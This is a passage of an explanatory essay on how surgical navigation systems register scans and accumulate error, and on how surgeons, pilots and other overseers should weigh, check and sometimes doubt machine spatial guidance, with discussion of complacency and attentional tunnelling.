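# How trust in machine spatial guidance weakens a skilled overseer's independent checking

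## How navigation systems locate an instrument, and how they err

A surgical navigation system shows a surgeon where the tip of an instrument is inside a patient's body by marking it on a scan taken before the operation, roughly as satellite navigation marks a car on a map. Neurosurgeons, spine surgeons and ear, nose and throat surgeons rely on these systems because bone hides much of what they have to avoid. The display usually matches the anatomy. But suppose a surgeon is drilling at the base of the skull, and the display shows the drill tip a comfortable 4 mm from the carotid artery, while the shape of the visible bone suggests that the artery is much closer. At least one of these indications is wrong, and the surgeon has to decide which before drilling further.

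Spatial guidance is machine output that tells a person where an instrument, vehicle or target is, or where to move it. An overseer is the skilled person who uses that guidance and is responsible for noticing when it is wrong. Pilots and ships' officers, for example, have to deal with displays that disagree with the view from the window. Overseers have every reason to care about errors but still miss them, partly for psychological reasons. The system can also be several millimetres off without any sign the overseer could notice, which limits what vigilance alone could achieve.

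A surgeon who notices a mismatch may still be unable to tell whether the computer has aligned the scan badly or removing a tumour has moved the tissue, as *Are Registration Uncertainty and Error Monotonically Associated?* (2019) points out. Bad alignment makes the whole picture inaccurate, while moved tissue can make it inaccurate for the brain even though it still matches the bone.

### From scan to crosshairs

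A CT or MRI scan first gives the computer a three-dimensional image of the patient. In the operating theatre, a camera sends out pulses of infrared light, small spheres on the surgeon's probe reflect them back, and the computer triangulates the probe's position. Some systems use a magnetic field instead. More spheres sit on a reference frame, a rigid bracket that the team attaches to the patient's bone or to the clamp around the head. The computer measures the probe's position relative to this frame, so the position stays correct if the patient and the frame move together.

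Registration links the frame to the scan by computing the alignment between the stored image and the real body. In one common form, the surgeon touches a few points that also show up in the scan, which may be stickers on the scalp, screws in the bone, or natural landmarks. These points are called fiducials, or markers. The computer searches for the rotation and shift that align the touched points as closely as possible with their counterparts in the scan. In surface matching, the surgeon instead sweeps the probe over the face and scalp, and the computer fits the resulting cloud of points to the skin in the scan. With either method, the computer then applies the same rotation and shift to every position of the probe tip and draws the crosshairs at the resulting point in the scan.

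Most commercial systems for brain surgery can turn and shift the image but not bend it, so the image stays the same if the brain sags. The crosshairs look equally sharp whether the alignment is good or bad. The neurosurgeon Gene Barnett commented that it is little wonder "surgeons want to believe that what they see is what they get". Labadie and Fitzpatrick, in *Image-Guided Surgery*, a textbook for ear, nose and throat surgeons, compare the danger to that of following satellite navigation over a mountain pass in bad weather. The surgeon most at risk is one who is working at the edge of their skill and doesn't know the system's limits.

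### The error on the screen and the error at the target

No alignment is exact, because nobody touches a marker at precisely the point the scan records. After the fit, each marker in the scan is slightly off from its counterpart on the patient. The root-mean-square of these distances is the fiducial registration error, and systems typically display it, or something like it, in millimetres. The surgeon instead needs the target registration error, which is the distance between where the system puts a point of interest, such as a nerve, and where that point really is. Nobody can measure this directly except at known markers or landmarks, as *Estimating FLEimage distributions of manual fiducial localization in CT images* notes, and a deep target is usually neither.

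A low marker error does not reliably indicate a low target error. Suppose four stickers are placed at the corners of a square on the scalp, and the skin slides between the scan and the operation so that all four sit 3 mm too far to the left. The computer shifts the image 3 mm to the left to match them, so the screen shows an error of 0 mm even though every structure inside the skull is now displayed 3 mm out of place. If each sticker had instead moved 2 mm outward from the centre of the square, no rotation or shift would improve the fit, and the computer would leave the image where it was. The screen would then show an error of 2 mm even though every target was displayed in the right place.

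What happens in general is that the fit splits the markers' errors in two. It absorbs whatever looks like a turn or shift of the whole head, and this becomes error at the target. Only the remainder appears on the screen. Four markers have twelve coordinates that can be wrong, and a rotation plus a shift can soak up six of them, so on average half of the squared error stays visible. Fitzpatrick (2015), in *Introduction to Fiducial Registration for Medical Applications*, gives the general formulas. Write FLE for the typical error in locating one marker, FRE for the fiducial registration error, TRE for the target registration error and N for the number of markers. Then, averaging over many registrations:

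FRE² = (1 − 2/N) × FLE²

TRE² = (FLE²/N) × [1 + ⅓ (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²)]

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the target's distances from the three principal axes of the marker layout, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the markers' root-mean-square distances from those axes. The layout strongly affects the expected target error but has no effect on the expected marker error. For four markers in a square with 12 cm sides, a target 12 cm below its centre, and an FLE of 2 mm, the expected marker error is 1.4 mm and the expected target error is about 1.9 mm. If the sides are 6 cm instead, the expected marker error is still 1.4 mm, but the expected target error rises to 3.4 mm.

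The formulas describe averages. For individual operations, Fitzpatrick (2009) proved in *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated* that, to first order, no measure of how well the markers fit gives any information about the target error, for a given system with normally distributed marker errors. In a simulation of 100,000 registrations, with four markers on top of the head and a target near the skull base, the correlation was 0.004. People probably believe otherwise because a correlation does appear when they pool results from systems with different typical marker errors. That correlation helps in comparing systems but not in judging the target error in a particular operation.

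Small tests on real equipment are consistent with this. Mongen and Willems (2019), in *Current accuracy of surface matching compared to adhesive markers in patient-to-image registration*, kept one extra sticker out of the alignment in eleven patients and measured how far off the system placed it. In the seven cases where the system estimated its own accuracy, the estimate did not correlate with the true error (R² = 0.04). In *The Impact of Operator Experience on the Accuracy of Neuronavigation Systems* (2025), an expert and two novices registered a printed head and touched eight known points, thirty times each. The marker error averaged 1.7 mm for all three, while the true error was 2.9 mm for the expert and 3.5 and 3.9 mm for the novices. The software's predicted target error explained only about 4% of the variation in the real one. This is roughly what one would expect from Fitzpatrick's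 proof, since the software based its prediction partly on how well the markers fitted in that registration.

The displayed number can even reward the wrong decision. Some systems flag the worst-fitting marker, which hints that the surgeon might drop it. In Fitzpatrick's simulations, dropping it lowered the average marker error and raised the average target error. Adding markers does the reverse in theory, pushing the displayed error up while the target error falls. (The benefit isn't guaranteed in practice: when Hwang, Kang and Kim (2019), in *Errors according to the number of registered markers used in navigation-assisted surgery*, went from three markers to seven on model jaws, target errors did not steadily fall.)

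The marker error is still useful as a warning. If it is far above its usual value, a marker has probably moved or the equipment is faulty, and the surgeon shouldn't trust the guidance. But a normal or unusually low value doesn't show that the guidance is accurate. Researchers have also tried computing a separate measure of uncertainty for each point in the image. *Are Registration Uncertainty and Error Monotonically Associated?* tested one such measure on clinical data and found a weak-to-moderate correlation with the actual error, which makes the measure somewhat informative but a poor basis for guiding a drill.

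### How the picture drifts away from the patient

Some alignments are poor from the start. Mongen and Willems found that surface matching located the test sticker with an average error of 5.35 mm, compared with 2.49 mm for adhesive markers. One system offered a step to improve the surface match, but the error grew in all four cases where they used it. The patient's position also matters because skin distorts. *Influence of surgical position and registration methods on clinical accuracy* (Furuse, Ikeda and colleagues, 2023) reports errors of 13.9 mm at markers on the side of the head when patients lay face down and the team matched surfaces to an earlier scan. The error was 4.5 mm with a scan taken in the operating position.

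An accurate alignment can also become less accurate during an operation. Stieglitz, Fichtner and colleagues (2013), in *The silent loss of neuronavigation accuracy*, rechecked known points during 55 brain operations. Attaching the surgical drapes added 2.7 mm of error on average, and attaching skin retractors added 1.2 mm. The overall loss was 1.3 mm after half an hour and 4.4 mm after five and a half hours. Other set-ups may have smaller errors. *Study on the clinical application of pulsed DC magnetic technology*, which tracked head motion with magnetic sensors, recorded average errors of 0.7 to 1.0 mm before the surgeons opened the brain's covering and 1.3 to 1.9 mm by the end.

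A knocked reference frame is the simplest cause. If someone leans on the frame and it turns slightly on its mount, the camera keeps tracking it, and the computer treats the frame's new position as the patient's. The size of the error depends on the knock, but a turn of one degree displaces a point 15 cm away by 2.6 mm. Small slips between head and frame may well account for part of what Stieglitz and colleagues measured. The screen does not show that the frame has slipped. *Reference markers in computer aided orthopaedic surgery* (2008) warns of collisions that move the frame without anyone noticing. Unless somebody sees or feels the bump, the only evidence is a later mismatch between the display and the anatomy.

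Tissue also shifts while the frame stays still. *Development and Validation of a Novel Methodological Pipeline* compared the positions of 29 points during an operation on a cadaver with their positions in a model built from the scans, and found an average displacement of 3.3 mm, ranging from 0 to 7 mm. A surgeon can sometimes see this kind of error at the brain's exposed surface by comparing a prominent blood vessel with its place on the scan, but deeper down there may be nothing distinctive to compare.

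Navigation in the spine has a further source of error, because the frame sits on one vertebra and the surgeon may be working on another. Guha, Jakubovic and colleagues (2019), in *Intraoperative Error Propagation in 3-Dimensional Spinal Navigation From Nonsegmental Registration*, found that in the neck and lower back the average error grew by 2 mm or more once the surgeon worked two or more vertebrae away from the frame. Breathing alone moved vertebrae by about 2 mm. In *Impact of a novel spine stabilization technique on intervertebral movement*, Friedlander, Külling and colleagues (2026) pushed on the third neck vertebra of a cadaver with the force a surgeon uses to place a screw. It moved 2.8 mm, and its neighbour, standing in for the vertebra with the frame, moved 2.0 mm. The display would have corrected for the 2.0 mm but not shown the other 0.8 mm. This hidden movement averaged 0.6 mm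 at one vertebra's distance, 1.2 mm at two and 1.5 mm at three. The mechanism is hard to dispute, but these measurements come from a single specimen with two fused vertebrae, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the stabilising robot they tested.

Some faults are obvious. If a person stands between the camera and the frame, a conventional system loses tracking and displays the loss. The surgeon can also tell that something is wrong if the screen shows the tip in mid-air while it feels as though it is resting on bone. Sideways errors are harder to notice. Because the head is nearly round, an alignment that has slipped around it will still show the probe on the skin wherever the surgeon touches the scalp. Mongen and Willems therefore criticize a popular quick test, which involves running the pointer over the scalp to see whether the screen keeps it on the surface. The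 test reveals error in only one direction. In *Hidden error in optical stereotactic navigation*, Mansfield, Mitchell and Burchiel (2018) tried multiple arrangements of a targeting system's parts and found that the greatest source of error was the angle of the probe to the camera and frame. Target errors reached 2.4 mm, yet no angle exceeded the tolerance set in the software.

### Four grades of guidance

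Navigation systems can present the same computed position more or less forcefully. The least forceful display is a pointer on a separate screen, which makes the surgeon look back and forth and translate flat images into movements in the wound. A more forceful display overlays the guidance on the live view. *SurgNavAR* (Thabit, Benmahdjoub and colleagues, 2026) describes such an overlay for two augmented-reality headsets, with a registration error of about 3 mm and a targeting error below 5 mm on models. When a marker leaves the headset camera's view, one mode of the software keeps it at its last known position, so the overlay can stay in place after direct tracking has stopped.

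A distance alarm sounds when the instrument's tip comes within a set distance of a structure marked on the scan. Navigated control stops the instrument automatically at a planned boundary. A robotic arm that holds the drill to a planned path, like the one Friedlander and colleagues used, is similar.

Registration error affects all of these methods, but they differ in what they let the surgeon check. Suppose the system places the tip 3 mm farther from a nerve than it really is. With a screen or an overlay, the surgeon can still compare the drawing with the tissue. An alarm set to sound at 2 mm stays silent until the tip is 1 mm inside the nerve, and until then it gives the surgeon nothing to check. Navigated control would let the drill run just as far.

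### Where machine learning comes in

Navigation systems use machine learning for registration and for labelling anatomy. Thabit and colleagues describe systems that use computer vision to find facial landmarks or the shape of the head and align the scan without anyone touching markers. They add that drapes and bleeding easily disturb these methods, and that most handle only the initial alignment, not continuous tracking. They also attribute much of the recent progress in medical imaging to open-source tools such as nnU-Net, TotalSegmentator and MedSAM, which outline organs and other structures in scans. Surgeons see such outlines as coloured shapes on a screen or an overlay.

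Automatic labelling can introduce errors that registration checks cannot detect. If the software draws a nerve 4 mm from its true place in the scan, the system will show it 4 mm off in the patient even when registration is perfect. Labelling and navigation errors are also hard to tell apart afterwards. *Intraoperative Evaluation of Semiautomatic Localization of the Facial Nerve*, a 2026 study of nerve paths that software reconstructed from MRI, found reconstruction errors about as large as the 3 to 5 mm that earlier work attributes to navigation itself.

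*A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over*, also from 2026, uses a marker of known shape, rather than machine learning, to register a spine scan automatically. Its reported target error comes from three points on the marker's own frame, which is a fair test of the matching but little evidence of accuracy at a vertebra several centimetres away. Touching landmarks by hand is slow, but it gives the surgeon an early chance to notice that the scan and the head don't match, a chance that automatic registration may remove.

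### What counts as an independent check

The overseer must judge whether the guidance is good enough for each movement that depends on it, and correct it or set it aside when it isn't. A craniotomy over a large surface tumour can tolerate an error that would ruin a needle biopsy of a small, deep one. So the overseer needs an estimate of the error at the target, which the system's own numbers don't provide.

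An independent check tests the guide's output against evidence that the guide did not produce. A second monitor fed by the same registration is not an independent check, even if its picture looks different. Neither is an overlay that agrees with the screen, or a low marker error. If the alignment is 3 mm off, all the displays built on it will be off by the same 3 mm, so their agreement shows only that the software is consistent.

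Surgeons routinely check the system independently by touching a point they can see or feel and looking at where it appears on the screen. Mongen and Willems consider checking several such points the only sensible way to assess accuracy in an individual patient. *CT-Navigated Spinal Instrumentations* describes reference screws that the surgeon can touch again before placing each spinal screw. *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies* discusses small holes drilled around the skull opening early in the operation. The surgeon can use these holes to check accuracy later and even to repeat the registration, but they cannot correct for anything that moved before they were drilled.

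Some checks are more independent than others. Touching a marker right after the computer has used it for the fit tests very little, because the fit has just brought that marker into agreement. Touching it again two hours later does test whether anything has moved. Globus Medical's patent *System for a surveillance marker in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a second marker attached to bone separately from the reference frame. If the distance between them changes, one of them has slipped. This is good evidence about whether the frame has been knocked, but it doesn't show whether the original registration was right.

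Even careful landmark checks can miss errors deep in the head, because accuracy varies through the head and a good match at the surface doesn't guarantee one at depth. Fresh imaging gets closer to the target but involves radiation. *Minimally Invasive, CT Neuronavigated Posterolateral Pedicle Screw Placement in Upper Cervical Spine* reports a median of three scans per operation and a radiation dose that surgeons have to weigh against the accuracy gained. A dye that makes tumours glow under near-infrared light can provide further evidence. Cho, Teng and colleagues (2020), in *Surface-Registration Frameless Stereotactic Navigation Is Less Accurate During Prone Surgeries*, gave it to 56 patients about a day before surgery, planned each skull opening by navigation, and then looked for the glow before cutting the brain's covering. In 12 cases, what they saw led them to change the planned cut significantly.

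## When trusting the guide over one's own eyes is reasonable

It is often reasonable for an overseer to keep following the guide when it disagrees with their own eyes. In the earlier example of surgery at the base of the skull, the display shows the carotid artery 4 mm from the drill, while the visible bone suggests that it is much closer. Surgeons use navigation because eyes are bad at judging what lies behind bone, and a surgeon who sided with their own eyes at every disagreement would lose most of the system's benefit. This complicates any account of why overseers miss errors, because some of those who miss them were trusting the guide exactly as much as they should have.

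The argument for deferring to the guide has four premises:

1. The guide's typical error is smaller than the overseer's.
2. The overseer knows roughly how large both errors are.
3. The errors are independent, so whatever misleads the guide doesn't also mislead the overseer.
4. The overseer has no affordable way to settle a disagreement with better evidence.

If all four premises are true, the overseer should act on a position very close to the guide's, even when it looks wrong. The first premise usually holds when the registration is good. The others are less certain, and the last is often false in an operating theatre, where the surgeon can touch a landmark.

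### Weighing two estimates

Suppose two people measure the same distance, and each is right on average but scatters around the truth. If their errors are independent, the most precise way to combine the two figures is to weight each by one over its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. Write G for the guide's estimate, E for the eye's, and g and e for their standard deviations. Then:

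best estimate = (G/g² + E/e²) / (1/g² + 1/e²)

People do something close to this without being taught. When they judge the height of a ridge by sight and touch together, they rely mostly on sight when the picture is clear and more on touch as it gets noisier.

Suppose, for illustration, that a surgical guide's error has a standard deviation of 1 mm and the surgeon's unaided eye has one of 4 mm. The variances are 1 and 16, so under the rule the guide gets 16/17 of the weight. If the guide puts the artery 4 mm away and the surgeon would have guessed 1 mm, the best estimate is 3.8 mm, so the surgeon's own impression shifts the guide's figure by less than 0.2 mm.

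A surgeon who follows this rule also follows the guide when it is wrong. Suppose someone knocks the reference frame and shifts the display by 3 mm. The surgeon's only clue is the gap between the displayed position and their own estimate by eye, but that gap is typically 4.1 mm (√(1² + 4²)) even when nothing is wrong, so the fault is hard to notice. A surgeon who treated every gap above 8.2 mm as a sign of trouble would raise a false alarm in about one in twenty sound cases and still catch only about one in ten of the 3 mm faults. Looking harder would help only if it made the estimate by eye more precise.

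A more precise measurement helps the surgeon catch more faults. If the surgeon touches a landmark whose position they can judge with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the typical gap between landmark and display falls to 1.4 mm. If the threshold is still twice the typical gap, false alarms stay as rare as before, but the surgeon catches about 55% of the 3 mm faults.

### Obeying, overriding and stopping to measure

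Guides also fail badly now and then. Suppose this happens in 1% of cases, and the guide's error then has a standard deviation of 10 mm. A 10 mm disagreement between the display and the surgeon's own eye is 4.7 times as likely with a failed guide as with a working one. But because failures are rare, this disagreement only raises the probability of failure from 1% to about 4.5%. It is far more likely that the surgeon has misjudged the distance. The gap would have to reach about 15 mm before failure became as likely as not.

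If the surgeon finds the same 10 mm disagreement by touching the landmark, the guide has almost certainly failed, because a working guide would almost never miss a good landmark by that much. A disagreement of just over 5 mm would make failure as likely as not.

So when the surgeon's visual estimate differs from the guide by 10 mm, overriding the guide would usually be a mistake. But drilling on beside the carotid artery would be reckless, given a 4.5% chance that the display is badly wrong. The surgeon should stop and spend a minute measuring with the pointer, because even a visual estimate that is nearly useless for locating the artery can justify that check.

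People can easily overlook this option when they think of reliance as a choice between obeying and overriding. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns lawyers who use AI, defines appropriate reliance as adopting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Researchers can score that afterwards by counting how often people accept correct output and catch incorrect output. This definition is less useful to someone who doesn't yet know whether the output in front of them is correct.

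### How often to check

Checks take time, and in surgery time carries its own risk. A check is worth making when

p × d × H > C

where p is the probability that the guide has failed, d is the chance that the check reveals the failure, H is the harm that catching it would prevent, and C is the cost of the check. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that touching a landmark takes one minute and reveals 90% of serious failures, and that a missed failure is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. With a failure rate of 1%, the check is worth 9 minutes and the surgeon should make it. At 0.1% it is worth 0.9 minutes, and the surgeon should skip it. But if the surgeon then notices a 10 mm disagreement by eye, the probability of failure rises to almost 0.5%, and the check is worth about 4 minutes. A sensible overseer of a very reliable guide can therefore drop some routine checks and still stop when something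 looks off. (For a drill next to the carotid artery, H is so large that a one-minute check would pay at far lower failure rates than these.)

The same reasoning shows how often to check during a long operation, when the alignment can go wrong at any moment. If faults arise at random r times an hour, each causes a loss h for every hour it goes unnoticed, and each check causes a loss C and always finds any fault present, then checking every T hours causes an average loss of C/T + rhT/2 per hour. This loss is lowest when T = √(2C/(rh)), so the best interval doubles if faults become a quarter as frequent.

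In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out a related rule for people who check AI-drafted documents. A draft contains a mistake with probability q, and a worker who searches steadily takes κ minutes on average to find a mistake that is there. Fixing it takes R minutes, while missing it takes up c minutes later. The best checking time is κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R). If q is below q†, the worker shouldn't check at all. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, which makes q† about 0.85%. The worker should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if one in ten contains a mistake, and less than a minute if one in a hundred does.

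Surprisingly, as long as checking is worthwhile, mistakes slip through in 0.85% of drafts however good the AI is, because the worker responds to every improvement by checking less. This worker catches about 92% of the mistakes when the tool errs in 10% of drafts, but only 15% when it errs in 1%. Both rates are optimal, yet anyone who looked only at the share of mistakes caught would conclude that the worker had become lazy. A worker who wants fewer mistakes to get through needs an easier way to find them, which lowers q†. *The Checking Problem* (2026), about AI in regulated firms, similarly argues that the cost of checking limits what firms can deploy more than the frequency of errors does.

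These exact results depend on Lijo's assumptions about how searching works, and a registration fault is quite unlike a wrong figure in a brief, since touching a landmark once may reveal it immediately. More generally, people who overestimate a tool's reliability check less and let more mistakes through. Overestimating reliability can also waste more time than underestimating it. In Lijo's example, believing that the tool errs a tenth as often as it does can add 33.5 minutes per draft, including the time lost to missed mistakes, while believing that it errs ten times more often adds 7. Lijo also tried this on an AI model that reviewed AI-written briefs. When he told the model that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. That experiment isn't direct evidence about people.

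### The dispute over complacency

Complacency strictly means checking a system less often than its failure rate and the consequences of failure warrant. Accident investigators use the word much more loosely. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, collects examples from reports on aircraft, parachuting and railways. Britain's rail accident investigators, for instance, had classed 75% of the accidents and incidents to track workers since 2005 under "complacency and over familiarity".

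The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this habit in 2000. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the real cause may be poor system design. They argued that a missed fault doesn't prove complacency by itself. Someone with several instruments to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even a perfect monitor will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal monitor would look and show that the person looked less often. Lijo's worker, who rightly catches only 15% of mistakes, illustrates why this comparison is needed.

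*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard. It describes a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and scores how efficiently participants divided their attention. When its authors applied the model to earlier experimental data, they found that people with consistently reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But these people became more efficient over time, which the authors took as evidence against complacency, since complacency should get worse as trust builds. This is a fair point against the idea that over-trust grows with time, though people can improve and still check too little.

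The same model also implies that the best pattern of looking doesn't depend on the automation's reliability, which seems to contradict the formulas above. The models probably differ in which losses they include. If a glance takes almost no time and any fault needs a response within seconds, the best policy is to look every few seconds whether faults are common or rare. If each check takes a minute away from an operation, the best frequency of checking depends heavily on reliability. So overseers can only be judged against the optimum for their own kind of work.

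Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, are more hostile to the concept of complacency. They argue that it swaps one label for another without breaking the behaviour into measurable parts, that no evidence could count against it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. They would rather study performance than guess at states of mind. The strict definition answers part of this criticism, because researchers can count checks and may find that they meet the standard. But almost nobody investigating a real accident knows the failure rate and costs needed to compute that standard.

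Defenders of the concept of complacency can cite experiments. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This helps designers predict the lapse, whatever they call it. But an ideal monitor would also look at the automation less when other work is waiting, so the pattern alone doesn't show that people look less than they should.

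A better reply to Moray and Inagaki is that one often doesn't need to know the exact optimum to tell that someone took too much risk. In 2015 a track crew near Doncaster narrowly avoided a train while walking back from a job on a line open to traffic. They had walked back that way earlier in the day without trouble and assumed they could do so again. One uneventful walk is very weak evidence about trains, and a train could have killed them, so they were taking too much risk on any plausible numbers. Aerossurance reports that Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, proposes describing such cases by asking whether people misjudged the risk or knew it and accepted it. For an overseer of spatial guidance, this seems a more useful question than whether they were complacent, since misjudging a risk calls for better information and knowingly accepting it calls for different incentives or rules.

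### When the human was wrong

Trusting the guide is easiest to justify where human senses fail in a known way, and flying without a visible horizon is the standard example. The inner ear can't distinguish speeding up from tilting backwards. When a pilot abandons a landing and applies full power, an acceleration of one fifth of gravity shifts the felt direction of "down" by about 11 degrees, and the aircraft seems to be pitching up. Pilots call this the somatogravic illusion, and a pilot who believes it pushes the nose down while close to the ground. The FAA's *Spatial Disorientation* (2022), a leaflet from the US aviation regulator, warns that pilots qualified to fly on instruments can become disoriented too.

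Collins and Dollar (1996) found 1,022 accidents involving spatial disorientation in US general aviation between 1976 and 1992, with 2,355 deaths. For airliners, Newman and Rupert (2020) found in *The magnitude of the spatial disorientation problem in transport airplanes* that 21% of disorientation accidents happened during an abandoned landing, compared with 4% of accidents involving loss of control. The number of disorientation accidents rose between 1981 and 2016, while the Flight Safety Foundation notes that accidents overall declined. Newman and Rupert think the illusion pilots experience during abandoned landings explains only part of the rise, and they lack the data to explain the rest. In *Spatial Disorientation*, Gibb, Ercoline and Scharff (2011) estimated that disorientation accounts for nearly a third of all mishaps. That estimate is less certain because it relies on their view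 that investigators have under-reported the problem.

Flight schools therefore teach pilots to defer almost completely to their instruments. The US Navy training text *Instrument Flight* tells pilots to disregard false bodily sensations and calls looking at the instruments the "only reliable solution". This is clearly the right rule for choosing between an instrument and the inner ear, but instruments can fail. A longer guide on the FAA's safety site, also called *Spatial Disorientation*, points out that an instrument failure in poor visibility can be just as lethal. In many older light aircraft, a vacuum pump drives the artificial horizon, while the altimeter works from outside air pressure. A pilot who doubts the horizon can compare it with the altimeter and airspeed, which don't depend on the pump. Good instrument flying thus includes checking instruments against each other, rather than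 against the pilot's sense of balance.

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon cuts the cystic duct, the short tube joining the gallbladder to the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. In keyhole operations, surgeons occasionally cut the common duct by mistake, with serious consequences for the patient. In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003) studied 252 such injuries using operation notes, X-rays and 22 videotapes. They judged that the primary cause was a visual illusion in 97% of cases and a fault in technical skill in only 3%. In 75% of cases, the surgeon finished the operation without suspecting an injury.

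In the most common kind of injury, tissue held the lower end of the gallbladder against the common duct and hid the cystic duct, so the common duct seemed to run straight into the gallbladder. As the surgeon cleaned the common duct, it looked more and more like the cystic duct they were expecting. Even after seeing an extra duct or leaking bile, surgeons still misread the anatomy in 33 of 88 operations, often deciding that they had found a harmless "accessory" duct. On eight of the videotapes the cut end of the upper duct was visible. Four of the eight surgeons recognised it, and Way and colleagues found no difference between the tapes that would explain why the others didn't.

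The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Way and colleagues counted a case as misperception whenever the surgeon deliberately cut one duct thinking it was another, or damaged an unseen duct while believing they were at a safe distance. Nearly all injuries by a competent surgeon would meet that definition, whatever had led to the mistake. They also worked from cases referred to them and knew how each one had ended.

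Surgeons can inject dye into the ducts and take an X-ray, called a cholangiogram, which gives evidence independent of the camera view. They did this routinely in 60 of the operations. The injury showed on 43 of the images, and the surgeons read only 9 of those correctly. When they took an X-ray because they already suspected an injury, they found it in 17 of 18 cases. Some of that difference must come from whatever made them suspicious. Still, the counts show that an independent check can fail if the person interpreting the result holds the mistaken belief.

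Way and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against a judgement one has already made. Some of the discounting may have been reasonable, because injuries are rare. *Critical View of Safety Minimizes Risk of Bile Duct Injury* (Peregrin, 2025) gives a rate of about 3 per 1,000 operations. If an odd-looking X-ray were 20 times as likely with an injury as without one, a surgeon starting from that rate should put the chance of injury at only about 6%. But a 6% chance of having cut the wrong duct is an excellent reason to take another X-ray or ask a colleague to look at this one. If the surgeons reasoned this way, their mistake was to carry on because an injury was unlikely.

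Neither example shows that people should defer to guides in general. Accident records list the occasions when human perception failed but omit the times when a surgeon or pilot was right to doubt a machine. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* describes AI being developed to label the ducts on the surgeon's video, and puts major injuries at about 0.15 to 0.36% of operations. That rate would be hard for software to beat. Suppose that surgeons misread the anatomy in 3 operations out of 1,000 and a labelling program does so in 10 others. They will disagree 13 times, and the surgeon will be right in 10 of them. A surgeon who always deferred to the program would do more harm than one who ignored it, while one who took an X-ray at each disagreement could catch all 13 mistakes with 13 X-rays, provided they read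 them correctly.

### Where the premises fail

The hypothetical surgeon knew that the guide's error had a standard deviation of 1 mm, but a real surgeon rarely knows this figure for the patient on the table and can't get it from published averages or the marker error on the screen. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 mm today and the surgeon doesn't know it. The best estimate would now give the eye 61% of the weight. If the surgeon still gives the guide 16/17, the typical error of the combined estimate is 4.7 mm, which is worse than the 4 mm they would get without the guide. The failure rate matters just as much. If 10% of registrations were badly wrong instead of 1%, the 10 mm disagreement would mean a 34% chance of failure instead of 4.5%.

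Calibrated reliance means trusting the system according to how likely it is to be right in the case at hand, so it takes more than a correct opinion of the system overall. A spine surgeon might be right to trust the display at the vertebra that carries the reference frame and distrust it three vertebrae away. *From Process to Evidence* makes the same point about legal AI, arguing that lawyers must know which tasks a tool does well and which it does badly to check its work in proportion to the risk.

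An overseer also cannot learn the failure rate without checking. Lijo points out that to be 95% confident that an error rate is below some small value q, one needs about 3/q checks in a row that find nothing wrong. In the earlier example of the one-minute landmark check, routine checking stopped being worthwhile at a failure rate of about 0.11%. Showing that a system is that good would take around 2,700 clean checks. A surgeon who did 100 navigated operations a year, with one check in each, would need 27 years, and the manufacturer would have changed the software many times by then. The simple rule leaves out what the overseer learns from each check about how much to trust the guide next time. With a new system, or an old one in an unfamiliar kind of case, this is a strong reason to check more than the rule suggests.

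The assumption of independent errors can fail in ordinary ways. A surgeon who mistakes one bony bump for another during registration may touch the same wrong bump to check it, and the display will seem to confirm the registration. Or the surgeon may glance at the screen before judging the distance by eye, which biases the judgement towards the guide. If the guide's errors have a standard deviation of 1 mm and the eye's have one of 4 mm, a correlation of only 0.25 between them reduces the proper weight for the eye's estimate to zero. A labelling program trained on surgeons' own labels might also mislabel the same configurations of ducts that surgeons do, so the two would agree in the operations where a warning was most needed.

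People tend to find agreement between sources reassuring without asking why the sources agree. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering quiz questions with help from AI models. Overall, the teams failed to take up correct AI advice in only 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them. When one AI model had confirmed a team's wrong answer, that figure rose to 64.5%. Surgery is very different from answering quiz questions, but the arithmetic of shared errors is the same. If two sources each have an error of 1 mm and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, they will typically agree to within half a millimetre, and averaging them reduces the error only to 0.97 mm. Independent sources would disagree three times as much, but averaging them would reduce the error to 0.71 mm.

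## Attentional tunnelling: missing what the guide does not mark

Even a perfectly accurate guide can lead an overseer to miss something it doesn't mark. Suppose an overlay outlines the carotid artery in exactly the right place on the surgeon's live view. The surgeon steers by the outline and stays well clear of the artery, but never notices a loose screw in plain sight a centimetre away. Checking the overlay against a landmark would not have revealed the problem, because the outline was correct. The overlay didn't show the screw because the screw wasn't in the scan.

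### What tunnelling is and what it isn't

*Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) defines attentional tunnelling as attending to one source of information, one hypothesis or one goal "for a duration that is longer than optimal", given what the person could lose by neglecting everything else. A display or cue can hold someone's attention in this way, and so can a problem. *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an Eastern Air Lines accident in 1972, in which the crew were so preoccupied with a landing-gear problem that they ignored audible warnings about their descent.

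Moray and Inagaki's objection about complacency also applies to tunnelling because of the words "longer than optimal", so a missed screw doesn't by itself prove that anyone tunnelled. Experiments can more easily show whether people miss more with a guide than without one, and most of the research measures this.

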